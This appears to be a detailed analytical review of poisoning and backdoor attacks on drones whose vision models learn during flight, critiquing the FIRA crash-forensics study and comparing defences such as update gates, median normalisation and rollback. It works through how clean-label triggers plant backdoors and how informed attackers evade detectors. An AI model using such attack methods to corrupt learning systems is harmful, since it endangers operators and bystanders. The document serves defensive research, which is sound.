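For each mission, the researchers first flew the drone by hand to collect 600 to 1,000 camera frames. They used these to train MobileNetV2, an image-classification network compact enough for small onboard computers. The drone then flew by itself and updated the model after every 32 new frames. A camera that records 30 frames per second would collect that many in about a second.

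A distance sensor labelled the frames in the obstacle mission. In the other missions, the model used its own predictions as pseudo-labels. For landing and following, it started doing this only after it had first detected the pad or the target.

The obstacle mission used the attack described earlier, with triggers on obstacles below the flight path. In the landing mission, the triggers lay near genuine pads, and in the navigation and following missions they appeared together with the correct objects. In principle, all of these are clean-label attacks, because the labels are correct. For example, a frame that shows both a pad and a trigger is correctly labeled as containing a pad.

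### How a correct label can create a backdoor

A constructed example shows how correct labels could plant a backdoor in a drone that follows a tank. Suppose the model's score for "tank" is

*z* = *t* · (tank in view) + *m* · (mark in view) + *b*

where each bracket is 1 if the thing is in view and 0 if it is not. The model starts with *t* = 4, *m* = 0 and *b* = −2, so it ignores the mark. With the same conversion from score to probability as in the earlier obstacle detector, it gives a tank a probability of 88% and an empty scene 12%.

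The enemy now paints the mark on the tank. The model correctly labels every frame "tank" and trains on that label. With a learning rate of 0.5, each step adds 0.5 × (1 − *p*) to each of *t*, *m* and *b*, where *p* is the probability the model currently gives to "tank". The steps get smaller as the model becomes more confident, but after about 95 batches, or 100 seconds of video, *t*, *m* and *b* have each risen by 1.

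The model now gives a 50% probability of a tank when it sees the mark without one, and a little more training pushes that above 50%. The probability is still only 27% for an empty scene, and for an unmarked tank it is 98%, higher than before the attack. The model would therefore pass a test on ordinary images, but a mark painted on a shed could lure the drone away.

### What the attacks did to the models

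The table shows results for the complete models from flights with one version of PX4. "Ordinary learning" means the drone updated its model in flight without an attack.

| Mission | Attack success after ordinary learning | Attack success after poisoning | Clean accuracy before flight | Clean accuracy after ordinary learning | Clean accuracy after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 82% | 96.0% | 98.8% | 83.9% |
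| Obstacle avoidance | 3% | 61% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 92.6% |
| Navigation | 0% | 56% | 98.6% | 99.1% | 75.0% |
| Target following | 6% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The trigger had no effect on any of the models before they began to learn in flight, so a static model would have been safe from these attacks. Learning without poisoned frames made the models only slightly more likely to respond to the trigger. The poisoned frames therefore account for nearly all the effect.

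Only the target-following attack did not change accuracy on clean images. After poisoning, the navigation model was wrong on a quarter of them and the landing model on about one in six. An operator who tested either of these two models on labelled images would quickly notice a problem.

Learning in flight brought little benefit even without an attack. It raised clean accuracy by 2.8 percentage points for landing and 0.5 for navigation, and did not change it in the other missions. But the models already classified at least 96% of the test images correctly before take-off, so they had little room to improve. A mission with fog or unfamiliar scenery would have been a fairer test of the benefits of online learning.

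Huang and colleagues do not report how many poisoned frames each model trained on, so the results cannot show how long a trigger must stay in view. They also did not test whether the backdoors would fade if the drone resumed learning from ordinary scenes.

### Does the story of the tank fit the numbers?

The study opens with the case mentioned earlier, in which a drone learns to follow tanks with a certain mark and loses them when the enemy removes the mark. The drone then hovers in place, which makes it easy to capture. Huang and colleagues say the story is based on one of their simulated target-following cases.

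In that mission, accuracy on clean test images, which contain no triggers, stayed at 100% after poisoning. If those images included unmarked targets, the poisoned model recognised all of them, so it should also have recognised the tank without its mark.

The constructed example supports the same conclusion, since training on marked tanks made the model more confident about unmarked ones. Removing the mark would work only if the model had come to depend on it. This could happen if the updates degraded what the model had learned about tanks, or if a tracker replaced its template with pictures of the marked tank, but clean accuracy should then fall. The story could still be right if the tank in the final scene was harder to recognise than those in the test images, perhaps because the drone saw it from an unusual angle. The study reports no test of this.

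The investigation that Huang and colleagues describe for this case doesn't match the story either. It concludes that the model confused two categories "when the backdoor was present", but in the story the failure comes when the mark is gone. They also sometimes say that the model mistook category 0 for category 1, and sometimes the reverse. The 96% attack success rate is good evidence that adding a trigger can cause errors, but not that removing one can.

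### How FIRA maps the drone before a flight

If a drone crashes in enemy territory, investigators have only what it sent by radio and an outdated model at the ground station. FIRA is designed to send enough data during the flight to rebuild the important parts of the drone's model and trace how its decisions reached the motors.

Before the flight, FIRA analyses the firmware to find its modules, the separate programs that handle jobs such as reading the camera or controlling the motors. Modules exchange messages by publishing them under named topics that other modules subscribe to. FIRA draws an arrow from each module to the topics it publishes and from each topic to the modules that read it. The resulting causal graph shows which parts of the software can influence which others.

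FIRA does this from the compiled firmware, without the source code. In the four firmware versions that Huang and colleagues tested, it found every module, but in three of them it also listed five that were not separate modules. Its connections were less accurate. The graphs were 80% to 90% similar to ones the researchers had checked by hand, but every graph contained the path that led to each crash.

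The vision model has far too many neurons to draw individually. FIRA therefore groups them by channel. A channel is a set of neurons that look for the same visual feature, such as an edge or a corner, at different places in the image. FIRA estimates how much each channel contributes to an answer with a method called layer conductance, which follows how the answer changes as the input moves gradually from a baseline to the real image. The score for a channel is

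score = average over images of (sum of its contributions across the image)²

FIRA ranks the channels separately for each answer the model can give, then links the most important ones to both the camera software and the flight software. In an example from the study, this reduces about 19,000 important neurons to 1,330 groups.

### Sending part of a model over a narrow link

Even these groups contain too many numbers to send continuously. In the study's example, one layer has 960 groups of 1,440 weights. At four bytes per weight, the layer is 5.5 megabytes, which would take about nine seconds to send at 5 megabits per second and about three minutes at 0.25 megabits per second.

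FIRA also has to send readings from the other modules. It sets the time between readings from a module with this formula:

interval = *B* × *T*₀ / [*w* × (1 + Δ*D*)]

Here *B* is the bandwidth, *T*₀ is the module's normal interval, and Δ*D* measures how much its readings are changing. The weight *w* is the module's number of connections divided by that of the best-connected module, which has 92. PX4's commander module has 20 connections and a weight of 0.22, while the battery module has two and a weight of 0.02. Modules report more often if they are well connected or their readings are changing quickly. But as printed, the formula makes the drone report less often when the link gets faster, so *B* probably belongs in the denominator.

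FIRA uses the remaining bandwidth for the model. It divides that bandwidth by the size of a neuron group to find how many groups it can send, then sends the highest-ranked ones first. It prioritises the deeper layers, which respond to more complex features. In most missions, the researchers tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 megabits per second, which they say is enough for roughly 70, 100 and 150 groups. For landing, they used 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 megabits per second.

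Huang and colleagues say that sending 70 groups at the slowest setting took an average of 1.8 seconds, but by their figures, 70 groups contain about 100,000 weights, or 3.2 megabits, which would take 32 seconds to send. If a drone updated its model after every 32 frames at 30 frames per second, it would complete about 30 updates in that time, and the copy on the ground would mix weights from different versions. The researchers expect updates to be much less frequent, which would reduce this mixing.

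They also report that FIRA added no noticeable processor load and used almost no extra memory. But the simulations ran on a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory and a powerful graphics card, so FIRA's processor and memory use on a drone's own computer remains unknown.

### Rebuilding the last seconds of a flight

After a crash, FIRA searches the recorded data for the first abnormal motor reading, such as a sudden change in power. It then works backwards through the causal graph, at each step following only modules that could have influenced the reading and that sent a message shortly beforehand. In one example, it traces a drop in motor power to a command from the vision model, and then to a camera frame.

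This method needs a visible motor fault as its starting point. The drone in the tank story loses its target and hovers, but its motors may be working normally, so investigators would have to choose the starting time some other way.

The trail can show that the vision model issued the last important command, but not whether that command was wrong. Because the model helps steer the drone throughout these missions, it would probably also appear in the trail after many crashes not caused by a model error, such as when a gust catches the drone during a turn the model correctly commanded.

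FIRA therefore also examines the model itself. It takes the neuron groups that arrived just before the crash and puts them into the ground station model. Investigators can then scan this rebuilt model for backdoors with any suitable tool. Huang and colleagues used *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), a scanner designed to work with as little as one ordinary image per category.

ABS sets one neuron at a time to different activation levels while keeping the rest of its layer fixed. If a neuron strongly pushes the model towards one answer whatever the image shows, the scanner flags it. It then tries to build a pattern that activates the neuron and adds it to other images. If most of them switch to the same answer, the model probably has a backdoor, and the pattern may resemble the attacker's trigger.

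Liu and colleagues assume that a trigger works on nearly any image. This assumption fits the rebuilt models poorly because they contain only part of what the drone learned. The real triggers worked on 11% to 24% of images in the rebuilt models, compared with 56% to 96% in the complete ones. ABS might still find the altered neurons, but the backdoor it has to detect is much weaker.

### What the 95.8% success rate counts

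Huang and colleagues report that FIRA correctly attributed 46 of 48 crashes (95.8%) to the vision model.

| Reported rate | Cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97.9% | 47 of 48 | The scan found a backdoor of some kind |
| 95.8% | 46 of 48 | The scan found the wrong answer that caused the crash |
| 72.9% | 35 of 48 | The scan found every poisoned answer |
| 91.7% | 11 of 12 | The scan found a backdoor at the lowest bandwidth |

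One of the two misses was a landing, in which the model mistook a scene without a pad for category 6, one of the landing-pad categories. At the lowest bandwidth, the scan identified categories 2 and 4 as ones the trigger could produce, but missed 6. Huang and colleagues attribute the miss to the small number of neuron groups that the drone could send, and the scan found category 6 when the link was faster.

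The scan also wrongly classified the other poisoned model it missed as clean, on a target-following flight at 0.2 megabits per second, though it found the backdoor at 0.1 and 0.3. The researchers explain that the groups ranked between about 70 and 140 still behaved mostly as they had before the attack, which hid the change in the top 70. This doesn't fully explain the miss, because the scan found the same kind of backdoor at 0.2 megabits per second with the other three firmware versions.

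None of the 35 cases in which the scan found every poisoned answer was a landing. The landing model has ten possible answers, and the researchers say the scans found 55% of the poisoned ones. Across the 12 landing cases, the scans flagged 60 of the 108 possible wrong answers (55.6%), so the researchers apparently counted all nine wrong answers as poisoned each time. The scans flagged the answer that caused the crash in 11 of the 12 cases. This is better than chance but less impressive than it first appears, because the scans flagged an average of five answers per case, and choosing that many at random would have included the one that caused the crash in six or seven cases.

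The figure of 11 out of 12 at the lowest bandwidth does not match the detailed results, which list 16 cases at the lowest setting for each mission. The scan found some kind of backdoor in all of them. According to the study's summary, 5% of the neuron groups were enough to detect poisoning, but the main results start at 70 of 960 groups, or about 7%.

The 48 cases are also closer to 16 crashes, each examined three times. They combine four missions, four firmware versions and three link speeds, but the speed of the radio link affects what reaches the ground, not what the drone learns. The study's conclusion reports only four different vision models.

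### All 48 drones were poisoned

These tests can't show how often a tool would attribute a crash to a model that didn't cause it, which an investigator needs to know. All 48 crashes involved a poisoned model, so a tool that attributed every crash to the model would have scored 48 out of 48 without examining any data.

Georgia Tech's announcement, *Research Gets to the Core of AI Drone Crashes* (2026), states that FIRA "distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical issues" in tests. The published cases do not support this, since none was a crash caused by wind, a flat battery or a broken motor.

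Such controls matter because backdoor scanners can flag clean models as backdoored. Liu and colleagues tested the scanner ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models. In a few of the clean models, a constructed pattern changed the answer on up to 80% of images. Some of these patterns looked like antlers, because the models had learned from training pictures that antlers are a strong sign of a deer. The backdoored models scored higher than the clean ones for every network and dataset where the researchers tested both, but sometimes by only 10 points.

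A drone could learn a shortcut of this kind without any attacker. If a delivery company put orange cones beside all its landing pads, a drone that labelled its own images might learn to treat a cone as a pad. A scanner could then find what looked like a trigger, although nobody had planted one. Investigators would need the camera frames to tell an accidental shortcut from a planted one, but FIRA does not send them.

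The researchers already have some of what they would need for a control test. Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues (2026), in *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix*, describe a software package with a clean landing model and ordinary flight data to update it. The study also measured attack success rates in rebuilt models, which were 0% to 3% before poisoning and 11% to 24% after. Someone who knew the trigger could therefore tell poisoned models from unpoisoned ones. Real investigators would not know the trigger and would have to rely on the scan, but the study gives no results for the scan on clean models.

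Independent reviewers reproduced results with the package, according to secartifacts' *Results*, a list of software checks for the conference. The package covers the landing mission and one version of PX4, so their success is little evidence about the other missions or about false alarms.

### What simulation leaves out

Oygenblik (2025), one of the researchers, calls the cases "48 real-world scenarios" in the blog post *FIRA Accepted to USENIX 2026*, but all of them ran in simulation, according to the paper. The researchers used real firmware and took the bandwidth limits from commercial radios. The camera images came from the Gazebo simulator, so they did not include flickering light or mud on the triggers.

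This probably made the attacks easier, since a real trigger varies more in appearance from frame to frame. The software package also describes its poisoned landing images as altered versions of the clean ones. If the researchers measured attack success on images like these, a real trigger seen from a moving drone might work less often than the 82% they report for landing.

The radio conditions were also favourable, because Huang and colleagues assume that nobody jams the link. A military drone may well meet jamming in the places where it is most likely to be lost. They argue that missing model updates would act like a slower link, but accept that losing too many messages between modules could break the trail from the camera to the motors.

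Another weakness could be that FIRA ranks neuron groups before the flight, using the clean model and its test images. Huang and colleagues warn that a group that seemed unimportant on the ground might become influential as the drone learns. An attacker who planted a backdoor mainly in such groups could keep much of the evidence from reaching the ground. The researchers did not test this.

### When investigators can recover the drone

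If the drone survives, investigators may be able to copy the whole model from its memory. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024), from the same Georgia Tech laboratory, describes a system that searches copies of a computer's main and graphics memory for the pieces of a neural network, then reassembles them on another machine. In tests, the system recovered all 30 models without error.

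Their test on poisoned models included the controls that FIRA's test lacks. They updated two kinds of network with batches of traffic-sign images in which 0%, 6%, 10% or 16% of the images carried a trigger. A scanner called Neural Cleanse then found the backdoor in all 24 poisoned models and flagged none of the eight clean ones. In four of the poisoned models, it also flagged a category that the attacker had not targeted.

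Neural Cleanse found backdoors even when they hardly worked, including one whose trigger changed the model's answer on only 1.3% of images. This makes it more plausible that a scanner could find the weak backdoors in FIRA's rebuilt models. But Neural Cleanse had access to every parameter, while FIRA supplies only some of them.

These tests also give some evidence of how long a backdoor can last. The researchers copied the memory after the models had resumed learning from clean images. A solid patch still worked as a trigger on 98% to nearly 100% of images, but a pattern worked on only 4% to 13%. The researchers fed the poisoned images directly to the models, so the results do not show that someone outside a vehicle could do the same.

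Investigators can find it hard to test a custom-built model even after copying its parameters, because they also need the code that runs it. In *Achieving Zen*, Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026) recovered both. In a drone example, they extracted 9.3 million weights, identified the model as a modified version of the object detector YOLOv5, and rebuilt a working version.

Both methods require a copy of the memory taken while the computer is running, because ordinary working memory is erased when the power goes off. They would suit a drone that behaved strangely but landed safely, or one that investigators reached while its computer was still on. If the drone burned, sank or was captured, investigators would have only the data it had already sent.

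## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Several defences make a self-updating model much harder to poison, and they work best together. In one benchmark test, where half of the input was hostile, an undefended model misclassified up to 74% of ordinary images. With three defences added, it misclassified about 20%, less than half the error rate of a model that did not update. But some defences did much worse when the attacker prepared for them. The evidence comes mostly from stored images, web traffic and simulation, so it is unclear how well these defences would protect a drone in flight.

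### Refusing frames before they change the model

In the running-mean example, hostile frames with a value of 5 pulled the mean past 0.8, and the drone stopped recognising ordinary views of the vehicle. An update gate that rejects any frame more than 2 away from the current mean, *m*, would block those frames immediately. The attacker's best option is then to send frames at the edge of the gate, with a value of *m* + 2, and to increase that value as the mean rises.

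Let *f* be the hostile share of the stream and *c* the width of the gate. Each hostile frame pushes the mean up in proportion to *c*, and each ordinary frame, with a value of 0, pulls it back in proportion to *m*. The average change per frame is

0.01 × [*f*·*c* − (1 − *f*)·*m*]

and the mean settles where the two effects cancel:

*m* = *f*·*c*/(1 − *f*)

If a fifth of the stream is hostile, the mean settles at 0.2 × 2/0.8 = 0.5, and the drone still recognises the vehicle. The attacker needs about 29% of the stream to raise the mean to 0.8. If half the stream is hostile, the mean settles at 2, where the gate begins to reject ordinary frames. With any larger share, the mean passes 2 and keeps rising, because only hostile frames get through.

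Kloft and Laskov derived the same limit for their anomaly detector. They assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm, the data and the current state of the model, so the limit holds even if the gate isn't secret, as long as the detector accepts all ordinary data.

The limit also holds only if hostile frames are spread through the stream. If an attacker's object controls every frame for a while, the mean rises by 0.02 per frame. It reaches 0.8 after 40 frames, or 1.3 seconds at 30 frames per second, and passes 2 after about 3.4 seconds. The gate then rejects every ordinary frame, even after the attacker has left. Without the gate, ordinary frames would pull the mean back down, so in this case the gate makes the damage permanent.

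A longer memory would slow the attacker down. Kloft and Laskov cite an earlier result that, when a detector weights all past data equally, the number of hostile examples an attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance they want to move the centre. If the drone averaged all its frames this way for ten minutes before the attack, the attacker would need almost five minutes of nothing but hostile frames to move the mean by 0.8. But the drone would adapt to new weather just as slowly.

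The gate has a similar drawback. Suppose snow suddenly lowers the value of every frame by 3. Without a gate, the mean would adjust, and the drone would recognise the vehicle again after 132 frames, or 4.4 seconds. With the gate, the drone rejects every snowy frame and never adapts. The same could happen if it took off at dusk with a mean it had learned at noon. Widening the gate to 4 would admit the snowy frames, but an attacker would then need only 17% of the stream to reach 0.8. Either gate admits the gradual change at dusk, but also an attacker's changes to the scene if they happen at the same pace.

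This gate needs only one subtraction and one comparison per frame, and no labels, so even the smallest drone could run it. Gates for real vision models need a more complicated measure of what is unusual, and many use the model's own uncertainty. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, tested two such gates on batches in which 20% of the images were hostile. After filtering, at least 15% of the remaining images were still hostile. The gates filtered out few of them because the attack had made the model confident about them.

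### Labels and warnings from other sensors

If training labels come from a source independent of the camera model, an attacker has to do more than fool that model. For example, when a pattern makes an obstacle look like empty space to the camera model, a distance sensor still correctly labels the training example "obstacle". This labelling needs no human and little computation, but the drone has to carry the sensor, and it cannot label a vehicle as a tank or a lorry.

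A backdoor is still possible when the labels are correct. Huang and colleagues planted one in their simulated obstacle mission, using an attack designed around the distance sensor.

Satellite navigation also needs an independent check, because a false position can corrupt what a flight controller learns. Panda and Guo built a monitor that looks for lasting changes in a trained policy's estimates of how well it will perform. In their simulation, false signals began after 100 seconds and shifted the drone's estimated position over 50 time steps, slowly enough to avoid conventional checks. The monitor detected the attack more accurately than the other methods they tested, with fewer false alarms.

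A learning drone could stop updating when such an alarm sounds. However, the attacker in this test was trying to evade older detectors, not this one. The policy and its ratings also stayed fixed during the attack. If the drone kept retraining them in flight, a slow attack might also shift the monitor's baseline for normal behaviour.

### Limiting what an update can change

Updating fewer parameters saves memory and arithmetic, so it is one of the few defences that benefit a small drone even when nobody is attacking. It can also limit lasting damage, as in Neural-Fly, where engineers can cap the force that the learned part commands. But it doesn't necessarily protect the model's current predictions. On CIFAR-10-C, Park and colleagues' attack succeeded in 83.9% of trials against a model that learned no parameters and only recalculated its normalisation statistics, compared with 72.4% against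 Tent, which does update some parameters.

Another option is to pull the parameters back towards their starting values at every step. For the running mean, the rule becomes

*m* ← *m* + 0.01·(*x* − *m*) − 0.01·σ*m*

where σ sets the strength of the pull. The mean now settles at the average input divided by 1 + σ. With σ at 0.5, the original attack, which had an average input of 1.0, moves the mean only to 0.67. But snow that lowers every frame by 3 moves it only to −2, so snowy views are still 1.0 below the mean and the drone doesn't recognise the vehicle.

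Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, studied this rule, along with a second defence that adds random noise to each update. They calculate a certificate, an upper limit on the average harm an attacker can do in the long run. It applies even to someone who watches every update and chooses the next hostile example accordingly. Designers can then choose settings that minimise

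(loss without an attack) + κ × (certified worst-case harm)

where a larger κ gives more weight to security.

Bose and colleagues show how to compute the certificate for estimating a mean and for linear classifiers, and leave other models to future work. The certificate holds only if hostile values stay within a known range and each example has the same fixed chance of being hostile. The second condition fails when a drone flies past an attacker's object, because it gets a run of hostile frames. Engineers also need examples of the conditions the drone might meet to choose the settings, but they can do that work on the ground.

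### Replacing the mean with the median

MedBN protects the normalisation statistics that many attacks target. In each normalisation layer, it replaces the mean of the batch with the median, the middle value. Suppose a batch contains the whole numbers from 1 to 9 and an attacker adds a tenth value of 35. The mean rises from 5 to 8, while the median rises only to 5.5. If the attacker added 1,000 instead, the mean would rise to 104.5, but the median would still be 5.5.

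Park and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls fewer than half of the values cannot push the median arbitrarily far, but the attacker can still move it a long way within the range of ordinary values. In the earlier example with water at 2 and roofs at 8, one hostile image in ten would push the median to 8. Real signals usually vary more smoothly, so an attack would typically move the median less.

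The table shows attack success against Tent, and the ordinary error rate of a model that only recalculates its statistics.

| Benchmark | Hostile share | Attack success with mean | Attack success with median | Error without attack, mean | Error without attack, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 72.4% | 18.4% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 79.3% | 4.2% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
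| ImageNet-C | 10% | 91.5% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Accuracy falls slightly on the first two benchmarks and by about three points on ImageNet-C. MedBN still measures the spread of the signals with a mean of squared differences, which a hostile value can inflate. Park and colleagues also tried using a median to measure the spread, but it substantially reduced ordinary accuracy.

Drones also use semantic segmentation for mapping. In tests on this task, an attack with one hostile image in each batch of three changed the label of a chosen pixel in 69.2% of trials with the mean and in none with the median.

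These attackers knew about the defence. One version of the attack also tried to keep the median of the hostile images close to that of the ordinary ones, but it succeeded in only 7.5% of trials, compared with 18.4% for the simpler attack. An informed attacker would use the simpler attack, so the lower figure is weak evidence that the defence works well.

Two years later, Nguyen and Nguyen achieved a success rate of about 80% against MedBN with a stronger attack. They explain that the median makes hostile images hard to calculate directly, because small changes to an image usually leave the median unchanged, so the attacker can't see which changes would help. Their attacker instead calculates the images on the original model, which uses the mean, and the images then work against the median as well. However, their standard attack controls half of each batch, the point at which the median's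 guarantee no longer holds, so the result doesn't show that MedBN would fail as badly against an attacker who controls 10%.

MedBN needs no labels, but the drone has to keep and partly sort the values to find the median, whereas a mean needs only a running total. A bigger concern is that an attacker could control most of a batch. A batch of 64 frames covers about two seconds, so an object that fills the view for just over one second would appear in most of the frames.

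### Combining defences during the update

Su and colleagues added defences one at a time to entropy minimisation on CIFAR-10-C, with half the input hostile. The table shows error rates on ordinary images under the uncertain and confident attacks described earlier.

| Defences | Error under the uncertain attack | Error under the confident attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Skip uncertain images | 35.9% | 46.2% |
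| Also compare altered copies of each image | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the parameters over time | 19.8% | 20.2% |
| All of these, with random resets | 20.3% | 20.4% |
| Random resets only | 50.7% | 29.7% |
| Static model | 43.8% | 43.8% |

Skipping uncertain images gave little protection against the confident attack, which left the model worse than a static one. Altered copies made the largest difference after that. This defence requires the model to give consistent answers for an image and its altered versions, which can disrupt a carefully calculated pattern. Random resets give each parameter a 1% chance of returning to its original value at each update. They helped on their own but added nothing to the other three defences.

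Su and colleagues designed the confident attack to get past gates that skip uncertain images, but not to defeat altered copies or averaging. Nguyen and Nguyen later partly overcame CoTTA, which uses averaging, by blurring, cropping and flipping images while preparing their attack. They suggest that these changes make the hostile images push the parameters in a consistent direction, so the effect builds up in the average instead of cancelling out. They did not tailor the attack to the averaging, so a more specialised attack might work better.

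None of these defences needs labels, but altered copies add computation because the drone has to run the model again for each one. Averaging needs a second copy of the parameters that change. This is easy for Cereda and colleagues' drone if it trains only the last layer, since 7,700 parameters take about 31 kilobytes at four bytes each. Averaging also slows adaptation. With the setting that Su and colleagues used, the averaged model takes about 700 updates to move halfway to a new set of parameters, or 23 seconds at 30 updates per second.

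### Testing the model and going back

A drone can carry labelled images loaded before takeoff, test each new version of its model on them, and restore the previous version if accuracy falls. This check might have caught the poisoning in three of Huang and colleagues' four simulated missions, but not the target-following backdoor, which left accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. An attacker who knows about the test can try to keep that accuracy unchanged.

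One hundred images from Cereda and colleagues' drone would take up about 1.5 of its 8 megabytes of memory. If training changes only the last layer, the drone can instead store that layer's inputs for those images, which take up about 0.2 megabytes.

Another approach is to look for unusual changes inside the model. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studies models that learn a series of tasks, such as new groups of objects, without keeping old images. The attacker can alter the images for one task but cannot see the model or any other task. In a five-task test on CIFAR-10, blurring or otherwise damaging the images in half of one task's categories lowered final accuracy from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy also fell on tasks before and after the poisoned one.

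Testing the model on held-back new images would not reveal this attack, because those images are damaged too. Pawlak and colleagues therefore save the model before each task and compare its internal signals before and after training. If the difference grows unusually quickly from layer to layer, they restore the saved version and skip the task. They set the threshold using one early task that they assume is clean.

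The detector caught 80% of poisoned tasks when the attacker applied one kind of damage to every category, and 60% when the attacker damaged only half of the categories. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first case and 86.2% in the second. These percentages are consistent with a test of 65 tasks, five of them poisoned. If so, the detector caught four attacks and raised four false alarms in the first case, and caught three attacks and raised seven false alarms in the second. A detector that never raised an alarm would also have scored 92.3% on such a test, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of detection here.

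The attackers did not try to evade this detector. Milder damage would have made them harder to detect, but it would also have weakened the attack. Comparing internal signals doesn't require labels, but the training in these experiments did. To use the detector, a drone would have to store a block of frames and the previous parameters, and learn from its first block somewhere the attacker cannot reach.

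### What theory guarantees about rollback

A sudden change in a model's parameters may mean that new data is poisoning a good model, or that good data is correcting a model that an earlier attack poisoned. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, address this with task-to-task verification. After each task, the method calculates a score from the last two parameter updates, removing the influence of everything before them. If the score is far above its recent average, the method restores the version from before both updates. It may therefore discard a good update along with a bad one.

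For a version with a calculated threshold, they prove that the model's expected error is at most proportional to

*K*²/(ε*T*)

where *T* is the number of tasks, *K* is the number the attacker poisons, and ε is the allowed chance of a false alarm when there is no attack. If *K* stays fixed, the error shrinks towards zero as the model learns more tasks. If the attacker poisons a tenth of all tasks, *K*²/*T* grows with *T*, and the guarantee disappears.

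Hu and Duan study methods that limit how far each task can move the parameters. They also prove that no general guarantee is possible for these methods if the attacker poisons a constant share of tasks and either shifts the data consistently in one direction or adds unlimited noise. If the noise is limited and averages out to zero, the model can still learn, and they propose a different defence that helps it learn faster. An attacker who wants a drone to learn one particular mistake would probably use a consistent shift.

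The proof for task-to-task verification covers an attacker who knows the model and the current data, including one who keeps each attack below the threshold. But it assumes that the model is linear, that the correct parameters are the same for every task, and that the attacker changes only the labels. An attacker outside the drone usually changes the images instead. Drones learn in flight because conditions change, so the method could mistake a real change for an attack.

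The experiments went beyond these assumptions. Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks at random on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the method detected all ten attacks on each dataset. On CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. They don't describe any attempt to evade the detector in these tests.

Memory is a serious obstacle, because the full method stores 3*p*² + 2*p* numbers for a model with *p* changing parameters. The last layer of Cereda and colleagues' network has 7,700 parameters, so the method would store about 180 million numbers, or 700 megabytes at four bytes each. Hu and Duan suggest an approximation that keeps only the diagonals of the large matrices, which would need about 150 kilobytes and would fit in memory.

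Periodic resets are simpler because they don't have to detect anything. The drone stores its original parameters and returns to them on a schedule. In the ungated running-mean example, the mixed stream of hostile frames takes 161 frames to move the mean past 0.8, so a reset every 150 frames would stop that attack, but a run of consecutive hostile frames would still succeed after 18. In snow, the drone would need 132 frames to adapt after each reset, leaving it only 0.6 seconds of normal recognition in every five.

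Resetting the model after each landing would sacrifice much less adaptation and would stop damage from building up over many flights. It would not prevent damage during a flight, and an attacker who knew the reset schedule could strike just after take-off. If the drone belongs to a fleet that shares updates, the operator would have to reset the shared model too.

### A simple controller that can take over

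A fallback controller limits what a poisoned model can make the drone do. This controller is simple, engineers verify it before the flight, and it doesn't learn during flight. A monitor checks whether the drone is still in a state from which the fallback controller can keep it safe. If the drone gets too close to leaving those states, the monitor switches control from the learning system to the fallback controller.

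A drone flying at 7 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 4.9 metres to stop. If it takes a tenth of a second to react, it needs another 0.7 metres. The fallback controller must therefore take over when an obstacle is still 5.6 metres away, plus a margin for sensor error. A larger margin makes a collision less likely but interrupts the mission more often.

The monitor and the simple controller need no labels and little computing power. They also don't depend on the cause of the learning system's error, so they can respond to an accidental failure as well as an attack. In Huang and colleagues' obstacle mission, a monitor using the distance sensor might have stopped the drone despite the backdoor.

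A safety monitor depends on sensors that the attacker hasn't fooled. If it relies on a false GPS position, it may classify a dangerous flight as safe. It also covers only hazards that engineers can define in advance. A drone that smoothly follows the wrong vehicle may never come near a safety limit. An attacker who knows about the fallback might also trigger it to make the drone hover where it is easy to capture.

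The static-fallback design in Sönmez and colleagues' survey was tested only in simulation. None of the poisoning studies described here tested whether an attacker could exploit the switch to such a fallback.

### When is a frozen model better?

Freezing the model completely prevents poisoning in flight, even by an attacker who knows everything about the model. Pawlak and colleagues make the same point about fixed parameters. Freezing needs no labels and no extra memory or power, but it does not prevent evasion.

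In the running-mean example, a frozen mean of 0 lets the drone recognise the vehicle as long as conditions lower the vehicle's value by no more than 0.8. The gated mean can also handle sudden drops of up to 2, and larger changes if they are gradual. However, it exposes the drone to an attacker who controls 29% of the stream, or all of it for 1.3 seconds. Whether the gated mean is worth this risk depends on how often the drone meets such conditions and how likely an attack is.

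The benchmark results of Su and colleagues favour defended learning, but they come from severely damaged images, on which a static model does badly. In Huang and colleagues' landing mission, ordinary learning raised clean accuracy by 2.8 points, while poisoning lowered it by 12.1 points. By that measure alone, learning without a defence is worthwhile only if attackers poison fewer than about one flight in five. The backdoor strengthens the case for freezing the model, because a single wrong landing can mean losing the drone.

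A drone can also run a frozen model beside the learning one and compare their outputs. For Cereda and colleagues' network, this would take very little extra computation if only the last layer changed, because the two models would share all the earlier layers. If the outputs increasingly diverged, the drone could stop learning or return to its original parameters. But they would also diverge when the learning model had adapted correctly to snow, so the drone would still need another sensor or a person to tell which model was right.
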